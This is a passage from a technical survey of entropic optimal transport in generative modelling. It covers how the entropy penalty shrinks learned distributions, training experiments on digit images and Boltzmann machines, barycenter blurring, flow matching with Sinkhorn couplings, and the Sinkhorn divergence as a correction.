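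The compression view also shows that smooth solutions are unusual. Rose reports a theorem, first published in 1994, that for squared error the best reproductions form a continuous distribution only if the data are some variable plus Gaussian noise of variance ε. Otherwise the reproductions are isolated points, and there are finitely many if they lie in a bounded region. The theorem applies to data on a line. In the plane, the best reproductions can also form a curve. For example, data spread evenly around a circle give a smaller circle, by symmetry.

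Data confined to an interval can't be the sum of another random variable and Gaussian noise, because the noise would sometimes carry points outside the interval. The best generated distribution for such data is therefore a finite set of points for every ε above zero. At small ε the points may be so close together that the gaps hardly matter, and a network that maps Gaussian noise continuously to samples can only approximate separate points. But when the ideal output is a short list of points, a generator does not lower the loss by filling in the space between them.

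The equivalence can also speed up training. The constraint on the generated side is redundant at the optimum, so one can drop it during training and compute the gradient with a single round of Sinkhorn's algorithm. Yang and colleagues found this 10 to 100 times faster than running the algorithm to convergence, with similar or better results. Dropping the constraint does not reduce the shrinkage, because the minimiser is the same. *Computing Capacity-Cost Functions for Continuous Channels in Wasserstein Space* (2025) uses the same log-likelihood form to treat compression and the capacity of noisy channels with one method.

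### When the shrinkage helps

Shrinkage is useful when the data contain Gaussian noise of known variance, because it can remove that noise. Yang and colleagues tested this on points drawn uniformly from a circle of radius 1, with noise of variance 0.1 added. They set ε = 0.1 and fitted 20 movable points to 100,000 noisy samples. The points spread evenly around the original circle, as the theorem predicts. Neural networks trained on the same problem placed their output on the circle less precisely.

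*Training Generative Models from Privatized Data via Entropic Optimal Transport* (Reshetova, Chen and Özgür, 2023) applies the idea to privacy. In local differential privacy, each person adds random noise to their own data before sending it to a company. A generator trained on this data with the exact Wasserstein distance would learn to produce noisy data. With an entropy penalty matched to the noise, so that ε equals the noise variance, the best generator reproduces the clean distribution, though it can't recover any individual's original data.

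They show that the loss equals a constant plus an average KL divergence. For each generated point, the divergence compares two distributions of the data point matched to it: the one in the plan and the one that the noise would produce. The average is zero only if the generator's output plus noise has the same distribution as the noisy data. Their proof needs only that the generator can produce the clean distribution and that nothing else it can produce has the same distribution after noise is added, so the class need not be closed under domination. The method works for other kinds of noise if the cost changes accordingly. For Laplace noise, the cost is the sum of absolute differences between coordinates.

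The benefit depends on knowing the noise variance. If ε is smaller than the noise variance, some noise remains, and if it is larger, the generator loses real variation as well. Clean photographs have no noise, so all the variation removed is real.

The penalty has a second benefit when the model is deliberately simple. Suppose the data are an equal mixture of two Gaussians of variance 1, centred at −1 and 1, and the generator can produce only two points. With ε = 0, the best points are the k-means solution, which assigns each data point entirely to the nearer centre. Because the clusters overlap, this cuts off the inner tail of each one and puts the centres at about ±1.17. With ε = 1, the plan divides each data point between the centres, and the best positions are exactly ±1. Rigollet and Weed give this as a reason for the penalty, because k-means does not find the true centres of overlapping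 Gaussians even with unlimited data, while maximum likelihood does.

When training data are scarce, the shrinkage is less clearly harmful. A flexible generator minimises the exact distance to n training examples by reproducing them. The entropic cost prevents this copying by merging examples that lie close together, and its sampling error falls faster with more data than that of the exact distance. In the Gaussian case, it also drops the narrowest directions, which favours a model with fewer directions. But the merged examples are local averages, not new samples from the target. More data reduce the sampling error but not the shrinkage, so an ε that improves a generator trained on a small dataset can worsen one trained on a large dataset.

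## What have training experiments shown?

The results so far describe the distribution that minimises the entropic cost. Training may not reach that distribution, because a network can't place every point freely, each step uses only a small batch, and Sinkhorn's algorithm often stops early. In most small experiments, the samples contracted as ε rose. There is less evidence from images, and two experiments on handwritten digits disagree.

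### Free points and small networks

In the simplest test, from *Unbalanced Optimal Transport, from Theory to Numerics* (Séjourné, Peyré and Vialard, 2023), the model is a cloud of points rather than a network. Gradient descent on OT_ε moves the points toward a crescent-shaped target, and the cloud contracts as ε rises. Since every point can go anywhere, this contraction comes from the loss and not from the limits of a network.

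Xie and colleagues trained a neural generator using a Wasserstein GAN with its critic replaced by Sinkhorn's algorithm and squared distance as the cost. As a control, they trained the same generator with their own solver, which converges to the exact transport plan through a series of small entropic steps.

The target was a mixture of Gaussians in the plane, and the generator turned two uniform random numbers into a point. As ε rose from 0.01 to 0.1, the Sinkhorn samples gradually contracted toward the target's mean. With the exact solver, the samples covered the whole target whatever the value of its step-size parameter. A one-dimensional version, with five settings between 0.01 and 0.1, gave the same result. The ε values are as printed, for the cost ‖x−y‖², and are half as large in this report's convention.

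In two dimensions, Sinkhorn's algorithm ran for 500 iterations and the exact solver for 200. Xie and colleagues gave Sinkhorn's algorithm more because it converges more slowly. The difference worked in its favour, so it is unlikely to explain the contraction. Small batches are also an unlikely explanation, since the exact solver used batches too and its samples did not contract. The main weakness is that the evidence consists of plots of samples over the target's contours, without measured variances, so one can't compare the contraction with the amount that the theory predicts.

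### A loss without the penalty

These runs are hard to compare with the theory for another reason. The paper's supplement indicates that the Sinkhorn runs followed the method of *Sinkhorn-AutoDiff* (Genevay, Peyré and Cuturi, 2017), the first version of *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences*. That method leaves the entropy penalty out of its loss, so the covariance formula does not apply.

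The earlier example with half the data at −1 and half at +1 shows how much this matters. With generated points at −a and a, the transport cost under the entropic plan is

$$\tfrac12(1+a^2)-a\tanh(a/\varepsilon).$$

Minimising this over a gives the last column of the table.

| ε | Best a for OT_ε | Best a for the transport cost alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.05 |
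| 2 or more | 0 | 0 |

Without the entropic penalty in the loss, the points still collapse to the mean, but only at twice the ε needed with OT_ε. At moderate ε, they settle outside the data. Moving them outward raises the cost of reaching the far data point relative to the near one, so less mass goes to the far point and the transport cost falls. In OT_ε, the penalty rises and cancels this reduction.

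This may explain why the Sinkhorn generators trained by Xie and colleagues also produced a tail of samples outside the range of the target, which grew longer as ε rose. The tails appeared in two dimensions too, but Xie and colleagues left them out of the plot to make it easier to read. They suggested that points with little probability receive very small gradients and so hardly move, but noted that this could not explain why a larger ε gave a longer tail. Generated points can come to rest outside the region the data span when the loss is the transport cost alone, but not when it is OT_ε. The two-point example is too simple to settle the question, but it shows that one loss can produce both contraction and outliers.

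These experiments confirm that a large entropy penalty shrinks the output of a trained network. They are weaker evidence for the exact amounts of shrinkage in the previous section, which were derived for a slightly different loss.

### Which digits are missing?

The best-known result concerns MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Xie and colleagues trained a generator with a single hidden layer of 500 units, in batches of 200. Its input was a point drawn uniformly from a square. They chose a two-dimensional input so that they could display everything the generator had learned by printing its images for a dense grid of points in the square.

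The Sinkhorn generator's images looked authentic, but the digits 2, 4, 5 and 6, which make up almost two fifths of the training set, were missing. The generator trained with the exact solver produced all ten digits. The grid covers the square evenly, so a digit that the generator produced a tenth of the time would fill about a tenth of the grid, and inspecting it by eye is a fair way to notice a missing digit. But inspection is a poor way to tell whether the other six digits had lost some of their variety in slant, thickness or shape, and it cannot distinguish a digit that the generator never produces from one that has merged with a similar digit, as a 4 might with a 9.

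The ε for this comparison isn't given in the main text, but the supplement includes results for different values. At ε = 0.1 the Sinkhorn generator covered most digit shapes, though training sometimes failed for numerical reasons. At ε = 1 it covered only a fraction of them. At ε = 10 it seemed to produce only the average image.

Genevay and colleagues had already trained almost the same model but reached a different conclusion about ε. Their generator also had 500 hidden units and took a uniform random point from the unit square as input, and their cost was also the squared distance between pixel values.

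| Experiment | ε as printed | Iterations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 0.1 | 500 | Most digit shapes |
| Xie and colleagues | 1 | 500 | A fraction of the shapes |
| Xie and colleagues | 10 | 500 | Only the average image |
| Genevay and colleagues | 0.1 | 100 | Similar to their run at ε = 1 |
| Genevay and colleagues | 1 | 10 | Similar to their run at ε = 0.1 |

Genevay and colleagues concluded that ε can be quite large, which lets Sinkhorn's algorithm finish in few rounds. They also found that batches of 10 gave poor results, and judged batches of 200 sufficient.

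Several differences could account for the disagreement. A different pixel scale would be enough, since the effect of ε depends on its size relative to the squared distances. The runs also used different numbers of rounds of Sinkhorn's algorithm, and a plan after ten rounds may be far from the optimal one. Both groups judged their results from grids of images, so their conclusions could depend on whether they checked that the digits were well formed or counted which digits appeared. The two experiments suggest that the ε at which digits disappear depends on details of the set-up, so 0.1 or 1 shouldn't be read as a general threshold.

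*Sinkhorn-AutoDiff* reports one count of the data a model covers, in a much smaller problem. The data were 150 measurements of iris flowers, 50 from each of three species, reduced to three dimensions. The model was three solid ellipsoids with equal weight. Training adjusted their positions and shapes, using ε = 0.01, 300 rounds of Sinkhorn's algorithm and 200 generated points per step. The three ellipsoids contained 35, 36 and 38 flowers. If no flower lay in two of them, they held 109 of the 150, or 73%.

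Even a perfect fit would not reach 100%. If the flowers of one species followed a Gaussian distribution, a uniform ellipsoid with the same covariance would contain about 83% of them, so the count is a little low. With so few flowers, and clusters that are only roughly Gaussian, the gap is too small to attribute to entropy. Repeating the fit at several values of ε would have been more informative. Genevay and colleagues report only that too large an ε gives a loose fit and too small an ε makes Sinkhorn's algorithm very slow.

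### Boltzmann machines

The earliest of these experiments used a different kind of model, the restricted Boltzmann machine. This is a network of binary units, some observed and some hidden, that assigns a probability to every possible binary vector. Training normally maximises the likelihood of the data, but Montavon, Müller and Cuturi (2016), in *Wasserstein Training of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, minimised an entropic transport cost instead.

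Samples from such a model are always binary vectors, so they can't drift toward an average as a generator's points do. Each training update instead lowers the probability of sampled vectors where the potential from Sinkhorn's algorithm is high and raises it where the potential is low. The penalty in the paper is the plan's entropy rather than a KL divergence, but the two give the same update when the samples have equal weight.

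Montavon and colleagues defined the cost as the number of positions in which two vectors differ, which for binary vectors equals their squared distance. They divided it by its average over the data, so their regularisation strength of 0.1 means a tenth of the average cost. This makes their settings easier to apply to other data than those of the MNIST experiments above.

The experiments used three datasets: images of the digit 0, maps of where plant species grow, and 128-bit codes for all the MNIST digits. For each dataset, the data and the model's samples were projected onto the two directions in which the data vary most. The machine trained by likelihood covered the data evenly. The machine trained on the transport cost produced small, dense clusters scattered over the data and ignored the regions between them. Its zeros were clean and round but lacked the variety of shapes in the data.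 As the regularisation strength rose from 0.025 to 0.4 in five steps, the samples contracted further on all three datasets.

This result is stronger because the machines had already been trained by likelihood and covered the data, so the transport loss made them lose coverage they had. The full objective also allowed for a likelihood term, which strengthens the result because any weight on that term would have pulled the model back toward the data. Montavon and colleagues found that the contracted model had a lower transport cost on test data than the likelihood-trained one, so the contraction was not a failure of the optimiser.

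They then checked the effect without any training. They drew 100 points from a standard Gaussian in ten dimensions and 100 from a Gaussian whose standard deviation θ they varied between 0 and 1, and computed the cost between the two samples. The cost should be lowest at θ = 1, where the two distributions match. At every penalty strength, it was lowest at some θ below 1, and when the penalty was strong enough, at θ = 0, where all the model's points coincide.

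But contraction also occurred with no entropic penalty. Montavon and colleagues attribute this to the finite sample, which keeps the distance from reaching zero and always favours a narrower model. Their check therefore confirms that the loss has its minimum at a contracted model, but it doesn't separate the effect of entropy from that of the finite sample. Entropy is responsible for the part of the contraction that grows with the penalty while the sample size stays fixed, but it may not be responsible for all the contraction in the machines they trained.

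The contracted machines were still useful. Montavon and colleagues hid nine variables in each test example (a 3-by-3 patch for the zeros) and had the models fill them in. In a second task, the models had to repair four flipped values among twelve. In both tasks, the machine trained on the transport cost was better than or comparable to a likelihood-trained machine and a simple density estimate. The likelihood-trained machine's guesses varied a lot, while the machine trained on the transport cost consistently moved unusual examples toward the nearest cluster, which a model can do and still score well on average because such examples are rare.

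### What scores on images can detect

Researchers use summary scores for larger images because nobody can inspect the whole output. In the later version of their paper, Genevay and colleagues trained generators on CIFAR-10 at several values of ε and computed each one's Inception score from 20,000 generated images. The largest ε gave the best score, although they saw no striking difference in visual quality. They suggested that small ε scored poorly because Sinkhorn's algorithm may not have converged within the rounds they allowed, and because the transport cost is harder to estimate from a batch. They suggested that larger batches might help.

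The CIFAR-10 experiments test a different loss from the digits experiments, so the two findings don't conflict, though they look opposite. The later version trains on a form of the Sinkhorn divergence, which includes a correction that keeps a large ε from collapsing the output. The CIFAR-10 scores therefore show that a large ε can make training easier, but they don't measure how much an uncorrected loss contracts the samples.

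Liu, Vu and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy-regularized Optimal Transport Generative Models*, trained image generators on the uncorrected cost. One model compared MNIST images pixel by pixel. Another, EOTGAN, compared features computed by a second network. They trained this network to bring batches of real images close together and keep generated images away from real ones.

They compared both models with a convolutional GAN and a Wasserstein GAN, training each model five times. They then mixed each model's digits with real ones in different proportions and calculated the Inception score and the FID of each mixture, using a classifier trained on MNIST. The worse the generator, the more these scores worsen as the share of generated digits rises. The pixel model had the lowest Inception score of the four, and its FID and the convolutional GAN's worsened quickly. EOTGAN did best on both scores.

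The pixel model's result is consistent with entropy having removed some digits, since both scores worsen when a class is missing, but also with blurred or badly drawn digits. Liu and colleagues suggest the cause is that pixel distance captures the meaning of an image poorly. Neither score can distinguish between these explanations, and a comparison at several values of ε would have helped.

EOTGAN's success shows that an uncorrected entropic loss does not always ruin a generator. The feature network helps, because it can stretch the distances between images and so weaken the effective penalty. Contraction may then be too small to notice. But FID and Inception scores on ten digits would not reveal a modest loss of variety within each digit, so the result does not show how much EOTGAN's samples had narrowed.

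## Does every use of entropy shrink the result?

Most of the generators in those experiments contracted as ε rose. Researchers who average images with what looks like the same penalty report the opposite error, blurring. They treat each image as a distribution of ink over pixels and look for the images' Wasserstein barycenter, the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of transport costs to all of them. Fitting a generator is the special case with only one target distribution, so one would expect the same bias in both problems.

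### What the penalty compares the plan with

In *Debiased Sinkhorn barycenters*, Janati, Cuturi and Gramfort (2020) traced the disagreement to the reference measure, the distribution that the KL term compares the plan with. In OT_ε the reference is P⊗Q, the product of the plan's marginals. The entropic image-averaging methods they reviewed instead used a uniform measure U, which gives every pixel the same weight. The continuous counterpart of U is Lebesgue measure (ordinary length, area or volume).

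A short identity links the two choices. At any pair (x, y), the density of the plan relative to U⊗U equals its density relative to P⊗Q, times the density of P relative to U at x, times the density of Q relative to U at y. Taking logarithms and averaging over the plan, whose first coordinate follows P and whose second follows Q, gives

$$KL(\pi\,\|\,U\otimes U)=KL(\pi\,\|\,P\otimes Q)+KL(P\,\|\,U)+KL(Q\,\|\,U).$$

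The last two terms do not depend on the plan. For two given distributions, Sinkhorn's algorithm therefore finds the same plan with either reference, and only the value of the loss changes:

$$OT^{U}_\varepsilon(P,Q)=OT_\varepsilon(P,Q)+\varepsilon\,KL(P\,\|\,U)+\varepsilon\,KL(Q\,\|\,U).$$

The difference matters when P is the distribution being learned. The data term stays constant, but ε KL(P‖U) is smallest when P is uniform, so this term pushes the learned distribution to spread out.

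Janati and colleagues worked out the net effect for Gaussians on a line. With cost ½(x−y)², the barycenter of Gaussians that all have variance σ² has variance σ² − ε under the product reference and σ² + ε under Lebesgue measure. If the variances σ_k² differ and the weights are w_k, the barycenter's variance S² solves

$$\sum_k w_k\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+4\sigma_k^2S^2}=2S^2\pm\varepsilon,$$

with the plus sign for the product reference and the minus sign for Lebesgue measure. Under the product reference, the barycenter collapses to a single point once ε reaches the weighted average of the variances. With one distribution instead of several, this is the Gaussian shrinkage already derived for generators.

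Lebesgue measure cannot serve as the reference for every problem, because KL(P‖U) is infinite when P consists of separate points or lies on a surface. The product reference always gives a finite loss, so it is the natural choice for generators.

### Moving samples and reweighting pixels

Many papers name no reference at all. Xie and colleagues write the penalty as ε times the sum of π_ij log π_ij, both when they explain why generators shrink and when they compute barycenters of images. For a plan with row sums a_i and column sums b_j, the same splitting gives

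$$\sum_{ij}\pi_{ij}\log\pi_{ij}=KL(\pi\,\|\,a\otimes b)+\sum_i a_i\log a_i+\sum_j b_j\log b_j.$$

A generator produces n samples with weight 1/n each, and training only moves the samples. The middle term therefore stays at −log n, so the loss equals OT_ε up to a constant and shrinks the result. When computing a barycenter on a fixed grid, the algorithm instead adjusts the pixel weights a_i. The middle term is then lowest when all the weights are equal, so the loss has a uniform reference and blurs the barycenter.

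Suppose the data are a single point y. There is only one possible plan, which sends everything to y. A generator minimises the average of ½(x_i − y)² minus a constant, and puts every sample exactly at y. A method that adjusts pixel weights minimises

$$\sum_i a_i\,\tfrac12(x_i-y)^2+\varepsilon\sum_i a_i\log a_i,$$

and the best weights are proportional to exp(−(x_i − y)²/2ε), a Gaussian of variance ε sampled on the grid. With pixels one unit apart in a row and ε = 0.5, a single dark pixel keeps 56% of its ink. Each neighbour receives 21%, and the next pixel on either side about 1%.

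*Differential Properties of Sinkhorn Approximation for Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (Luise, Rudi and colleagues, 2018) makes the same calculation for the barycenter, or average, of two points. The exact barycenter is the point halfway between them, while the entropic one spreads over the grid around it. The paper proposes keeping the entropic plan but counting only its transport cost in the loss. In this example, that recovers the exact barycenter at every ε, because there is again only one possible plan between a candidate barycenter and each point.

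Janati and colleagues compared several barycenter methods on ten images of nested ellipses, each 60 pixels on a side. They used ε = 0.002 with cost ‖x−y‖² on the unit square, which is equivalent to ε = 0.001 with the halved cost. If the Gaussian formula is a fair guide, the entropic blur has a standard deviation of about 0.03 of the image's width, or two pixels. The exact Wasserstein barycenter and the one computed with the loss of Luise and colleagues did not have this blur. Xie and colleagues also obtained sharper barycenters with their exact solver, which had corrected the shrinkage in generators too.

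### Four losses on one Gaussian

A single example makes the sizes of these errors comparable. Let the data be Gaussian on a line with variance 1, and let the generator produce a Gaussian with the same mean and variance b. The optimal plan is also Gaussian, so one number describes it, the covariance c between matched points. Its transport cost is ½(1 + b) − c and its KL term is −½ log(1 − c²/b). Choosing c to minimise cost plus ε times KL gives

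$$c^2+\varepsilon c=b,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c=\sqrt{b+\varepsilon^2/4}-\varepsilon/2.$$

Since c is already optimal, we can hold it fixed when differentiating the OT_ε loss with respect to b. The derivative is ½(1 − c/b), which is zero when c = b. Substituting c = b into the equation for c gives b = 1 − ε, or 0.5 at ε = 0.5.

If the loss is only the entropic plan's transport cost, without the penalty, it equals ½(1 + b) − √(b + ε²/4) + ε/2. This is lowest at b = 1 − ε²/4, or 0.9375 when ε = 0.5. Exact transport would give ½(1 + b) − √b, which is lowest at b = 1. For data of variance s², the entropic minimum is at b = s² − ε²/(4s²).

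A uniform reference adds ε times the integral of p log p to the loss, where p is the generator's density. For a Gaussian, the added term is −(ε/2) log b plus a constant. The derivative is now zero when b = c + ε, which gives b = 1 + ε, or 1.5 when ε = 0.5.

**Half of that extra term.** The condition becomes b = c + ε/2, so b² − ε²/4 = b and

$$b=\tfrac12\Big(1+\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}\Big),$$

or about 1.06. Chizat (2023), in *Doubly Regularized Entropic Wasserstein Barycenters*, proposed this loss. He distinguishes the inner penalty on the plan from an outer penalty on the learned distribution and gives each its own strength.

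| Loss | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OT_ε | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Transport cost of the same plan | 0.998 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Uniform reference | 1.10 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| OT_ε plus half the outer entropy | 1.002 | 1.06 | 1.21 | 1.62 |

The correct variance is 1 throughout. The Sinkhorn divergence gives exactly 1 at every ε in this example.

Chizat's theory explains why half is the right amount. For smooth densities and small ε, OT_ε equals the exact cost minus (ε/2)∫p log p, plus terms that do not depend on the generator and an error of order ε². The integral is larger for concentrated distributions, so subtracting it favours them. Using a uniform reference adds ε∫p log p, which reverses the bias without changing its size. Adding half as much cancels the bias to first order. For Gaussian data, exact cancellation requires a slightly smaller strength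 that depends on the variance of the data, 0.219 instead of 0.25 in the example.

The inner and outer penalties have opposite effects, so an outer penalty alone blurs more than the two together. *Computational Guarantees for Doubly Entropic Wasserstein Barycenters via Damped Sinkhorn Iterations* (2023), one of the later papers to use this classification, lists an inner penalty alone as shrinking, and an outer penalty alone, or both at equal strength, as blurring. With exact transport and an outer penalty of 0.5, the example's variance would be 1.87.

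The two intermediate losses look equally good on a Gaussian, but either can fail in other settings. The value of 0.94 for the transport cost alone assumes a Gaussian generator. In the earlier example with two data points, the same loss pushed the generated points outside the data. Chizat's expansion assumes that the data have a smooth density. If the data are a single point, the half-strength penalty spreads the learned distribution into a Gaussian of variance ε/2, whereas OT_ε recovers the point exactly. The outer penalty is also infinite for a typical image generator, because its outputs lie on a surface of lower dimension than the image space. Chizat's algorithm instead moves a cloud of points, and implements the outer penalty by adding fresh Gaussian noise to every point at each gradient step.

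### Drawing a partner from the plan

In all four losses, the generated distribution can change, and entropy alters which distribution minimises the loss. Other methods use the same entropic plan but fix both of its marginals in advance.

*Foundations of Schrödinger Bridges for Generative Modeling* (Tang, 2026) defines the Schrödinger bridge as the random process that deviates least, in relative entropy, from a reference process while starting in one given distribution and ending in another. If the reference is Brownian motion (continuous random jitter) with variance ε per unit of time, running for one unit, its probability density of going from x to y is proportional to exp(−‖x−y‖²/2ε). These values are the entries of the matrix K from Sinkhorn's algorithm. The joint distribution of the bridge's start and end points is therefore the entropic transport plan with penalty ε.

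To generate a sample, the bridge starts from a noise point and follows a random path to one of the data points that the plan matches to it. The end distribution is constrained to equal the data distribution, so it does so at every ε. If noise and data are both standard Gaussians and ε = 0.5, the covariance between start and end is 0.78 instead of 1, but the variance at the end is still 1. A larger ε makes the end point less predictable from the start but doesn't reduce the variety of the samples. This holds for the exact bridge, and a network that approximates it can still make other errors.

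Replacing the random partner with the average of all partners, called the barycentric projection, brings the shrinkage back. For the two standard Gaussians this projection is T(x) = 0.78x, so a generator that returned T(x) would have variance 0.61. The missing 0.39 is the variance of the data matched to one noise point. Computing a new plan from these outputs and projecting again would reduce the variance to 0.53. Repeating this would reduce it to 0.51 and eventually to 0.5, the variance that minimises OT_ε.

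In *Multisample Flow Matching*, Pooladian, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when a network learns such an average. They computed exact transport plans, without entropy, between small batches from two mixtures of Gaussians, then trained a network to predict each point's partner with a squared error. The best prediction under this error is the average partner, and a point can have several partners because they differ between batches. In 64 dimensions, the KL divergence between the data and the network's output was 335, compared with 0.14 for a flow model trained on the same pairs. The network's outputs were also closer to their starting points than the training partners were, with an average squared distance of 66 against 93, as one would expect if averaging drew them toward the middle.

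### Flow models and their step size

The flow model in that comparison also learns averages, so it may seem surprising that it doesn't shrink. Its training method, flow matching, works as follows:

1. The program draws a noise point x₀, a data point x₁ and a random time t between 0 and 1.
2. It places a point on the straight line between them, at x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁.
3. It trains a network to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from x_t and t alone.

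Many lines cross near any x_t, so the network learns their average velocity. To generate a sample, the program starts at a noise point and follows the predicted velocity in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1.

Averaging velocities, unlike averaging destinations, does not shrink the result. At each place and time, the average velocity carries the same net flow of probability as the separate lines did, so points that follow it have the same distribution as x_t at every t, and reach the data distribution at t = 1. Pooladian and colleagues prove this for any pairing of noise and data that has the correct marginals. They also prove that drawing pairs from plans between batches keeps the marginals correct, because all rows of the plan have the same sum, as do all columns. The result covers entropic plans at any ε, provided that Sinkhorn's algorithm has converged. Otherwise some data points would be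 drawn too often.

The guarantee holds only for small steps. With a single step from t = 0 to t = 1, a noise point x₀ moves by the average of x₁ − x₀ and lands on its barycentric projection. For standard Gaussian noise and data, the average velocity has a simple formula, so one can calculate the output variance for any number of equal steps.

| Steps | Random pairing (ε infinite) | Entropic pairing, ε = 0.5 | Exact pairing |
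|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a flow model, then, a smaller ε mainly improves accuracy at few steps. Klein, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested this on images in *On Fitting Flow Models with Large Sinkhorn Couplings*, varying both ε and n, the number of noise and data points that Sinkhorn's algorithm pairs at once. Earlier work mostly used 256 points, and they used up to about two million on artificial data. The table gives the FID of models trained on small ImageNet photographs. With a fixed number of steps, each step takes one pass through the network. The last column uses a solver that chooses its own step sizes and needs about 115 passes for the smaller pictures and 269 for the larger ones.

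| Pictures and pairing | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32, random | 66.4 | 24.3 | 12.1 | 5.55 |
| 32 by 32, Sinkhorn, n = 2,048 | 38.2 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.89 |
| 32 by 32, Sinkhorn, n = 524,288 | 31.5 | 14.8 | 9.19 | 4.85 |
| 64 by 64, random | 80.1 | 37.0 | 19.5 | 9.32 |
| 64 by 64, Sinkhorn, n = 131,072 | 46.9 | 23.9 | 15.4 | 8.99 |

The pairing makes a large difference at four steps and very little with the adaptive solver, as expected if it changes the paths but not where they end. FID alone isn't enough to tell how much of the error at four steps is contraction.

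Klein and colleagues set ε relative to the spread of the costs in each batch, and the table uses a tenth of the costs' standard deviation. To compare pairings across datasets, they rescaled the plan's entropy to run from 0 for a one-to-one matching to 1 for random pairing. Plans with lower entropy generally gave straighter paths, but lowering ε helped less in higher dimensions and made Sinkhorn's algorithm slower. Klein and colleagues recommend a rescaled entropy of about 0.1.

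## How can the shrinkage be removed?

A flow model keeps its variety because both ends of its transport plan stay fixed. A generator trained on the entropic cost can move its own end, which allows its output to shrink. Removing the shrinkage means changing the loss, the solver or the samples, and the usual choice is the loss.

### Subtracting the self-costs

The Sinkhorn divergence between the generated distribution P and the data distribution Q is

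$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)=OT_\varepsilon(P,Q)-\tfrac12 OT_\varepsilon(P,P)-\tfrac12 OT_\varepsilon(Q,Q).$$

The generator's self-cost, the middle term, is the only subtracted term that affects training. A spread-out distribution has a higher entropic cost to itself than a concentrated one, so subtracting this cost rewards spread.

As ε tends to 0, both self-costs vanish and S_ε becomes the exact transport cost, ½W2². As ε tends to infinity, all three plans become independent plans. With the squared-distance cost, expanding the squares cancels both variances and leaves

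$$S_\infty(P,Q)=\tfrac12\|\mathbb E[x]-\mathbb E[y]\|^2,$$

which compares only the means. With the plain distance as the cost, the limit is the energy distance,

$$\mathbb E\|x-y\|-\tfrac12\mathbb E\|x-x'\|-\tfrac12\mathbb E\|y-y'\|,$$

where x′ and y′ are second, independent draws. This is a kernel distance, also called a maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two distributions by averaging a similarity function over pairs of points. It is zero only when the distributions are equal. But Feydy and colleagues show that its gradient vanishes at the outermost generated points, so some samples lag behind.

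For every finite ε above 0, Feydy and colleagues prove that S_ε is never negative, is zero only when P equals Q, and is convex in each distribution separately. They also prove that it tends to zero if and only if the generated distribution converges to the data. The theorem requires both distributions to lie in a bounded region, the cost to be Lipschitz, and the function exp(−cost/ε) to be a positive universal kernel, roughly one that gives a kernel distance of zero only for equal distributions. The distance and the squared distance both satisfy the conditions on the cost. Janati and colleagues extend the convexity result to unbounded distributions with Gaussian-like tails, which is needed to cover Gaussians.

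The proof is short. Let f_P be the potential of the plan between P and itself, and f_Q the same for Q. Since OT_ε is convex in each argument, it lies above its tangents, so

$$OT_\varepsilon(P,Q)\ge OT_\varepsilon(P,P)+\int f_P\,d(Q-P),\qquad OT_\varepsilon(P,Q)\ge OT_\varepsilon(Q,Q)+\int f_Q\,d(P-Q).$$

Averaging the two inequalities gives

$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)\ge\tfrac12\int (f_Q-f_P)\,d(P-Q).$$

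The function −½OT_ε(P,P) has slope −f_P, and the condition on the kernel makes it strictly convex. Its slope therefore changes in the same direction as P, so the right-hand side is positive unless P equals Q.

### A pull toward the data and a push from the model

The gradient formula for OT_ε applies to both terms that contain P. Gradient descent moves a generated point x in the direction

$$V(x)=T_Q(x)-T_P(x),$$

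which works like a force on the point. T_Q(x) is the barycentric projection of x onto the data, and T_P(x) is its projection onto the model itself. A point at the edge of the model has partners mostly further in, so T_P(x) lies inward of x, and subtracting it pushes the point out.

When the model equals the data, the two plans are the same, so they cancel and the force is zero. He and colleagues show that the plans still cancel if Sinkhorn's algorithm stops early, provided that both use the same number of rounds, because each then contains the same error.

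The earlier example with data at −1 and 1 and generated points at −a and a shows the correction at work. The average of the matched data is still tanh(a/ε). The model's plan with itself sends a share 1/(1 + e^{2a²/ε}) of each point's mass to the other point, so the average of the matched generated points is a·tanh(a²/ε). The force on the point at a is

$$V(a)=\tanh(a/\varepsilon)-a\tanh(a^2/\varepsilon).$$

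The first term is larger when a is between 0 and 1, and the second is larger when a is above 1. So the points can rest only at a = 0 or a = 1, whatever the value of ε. At ε = 0.9, the uncorrected loss left them at a = 0.525. The corrected force there is 0.37 outward, and if the points take the full step each time, they move to 0.894, then 1.018, then 0.996.

The correction requires a second plan at every training step. Feydy and colleagues speed this up with a version of Sinkhorn's algorithm for the symmetric problem, which averages each new potential with the old one. It usually needs only three rounds, whereas the plan between model and data takes 10 or 20 at a moderate ε. On point clouds in three dimensions, the whole divergence took 20 to 50 times as long to compute as a kernel distance. T_P is also hard to estimate from a batch, because each sampled point can match itself.

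### Gaussian data keep their variance

Let the data be Gaussian on a line with variance v, and let the generator produce a Gaussian with the same mean and variance b. The covariance c between matched points solves c² + εc = bv, and OT_ε changes with b at the rate ½(1 − c/b). In the model's plan with itself, the covariance c′ solves c′² + εc′ = b². Half of the self-cost changes at the rate ½(1 − c′/b), because b enters OT_ε(P, P) through both of its arguments. Subtracting gives

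$$\frac{dS_\varepsilon}{db}=\frac{c'-c}{2b}.$$

This is zero when c′ = c, which requires b² = bv and so b = v. The learned variance is therefore exact at every ε, even where the uncorrected loss would collapse the model to a point.

Janati and colleagues prove the corresponding result for Wasserstein barycenters. If the Gaussians in the average all have the same variance, the corrected barycenter has it too. If the variances differ, a little of the dependence on ε remains, because the barycenter's standard deviation S solves

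$$\sum_k w_k\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+4\sigma_k^2S^2}=\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+4S^4}.$$

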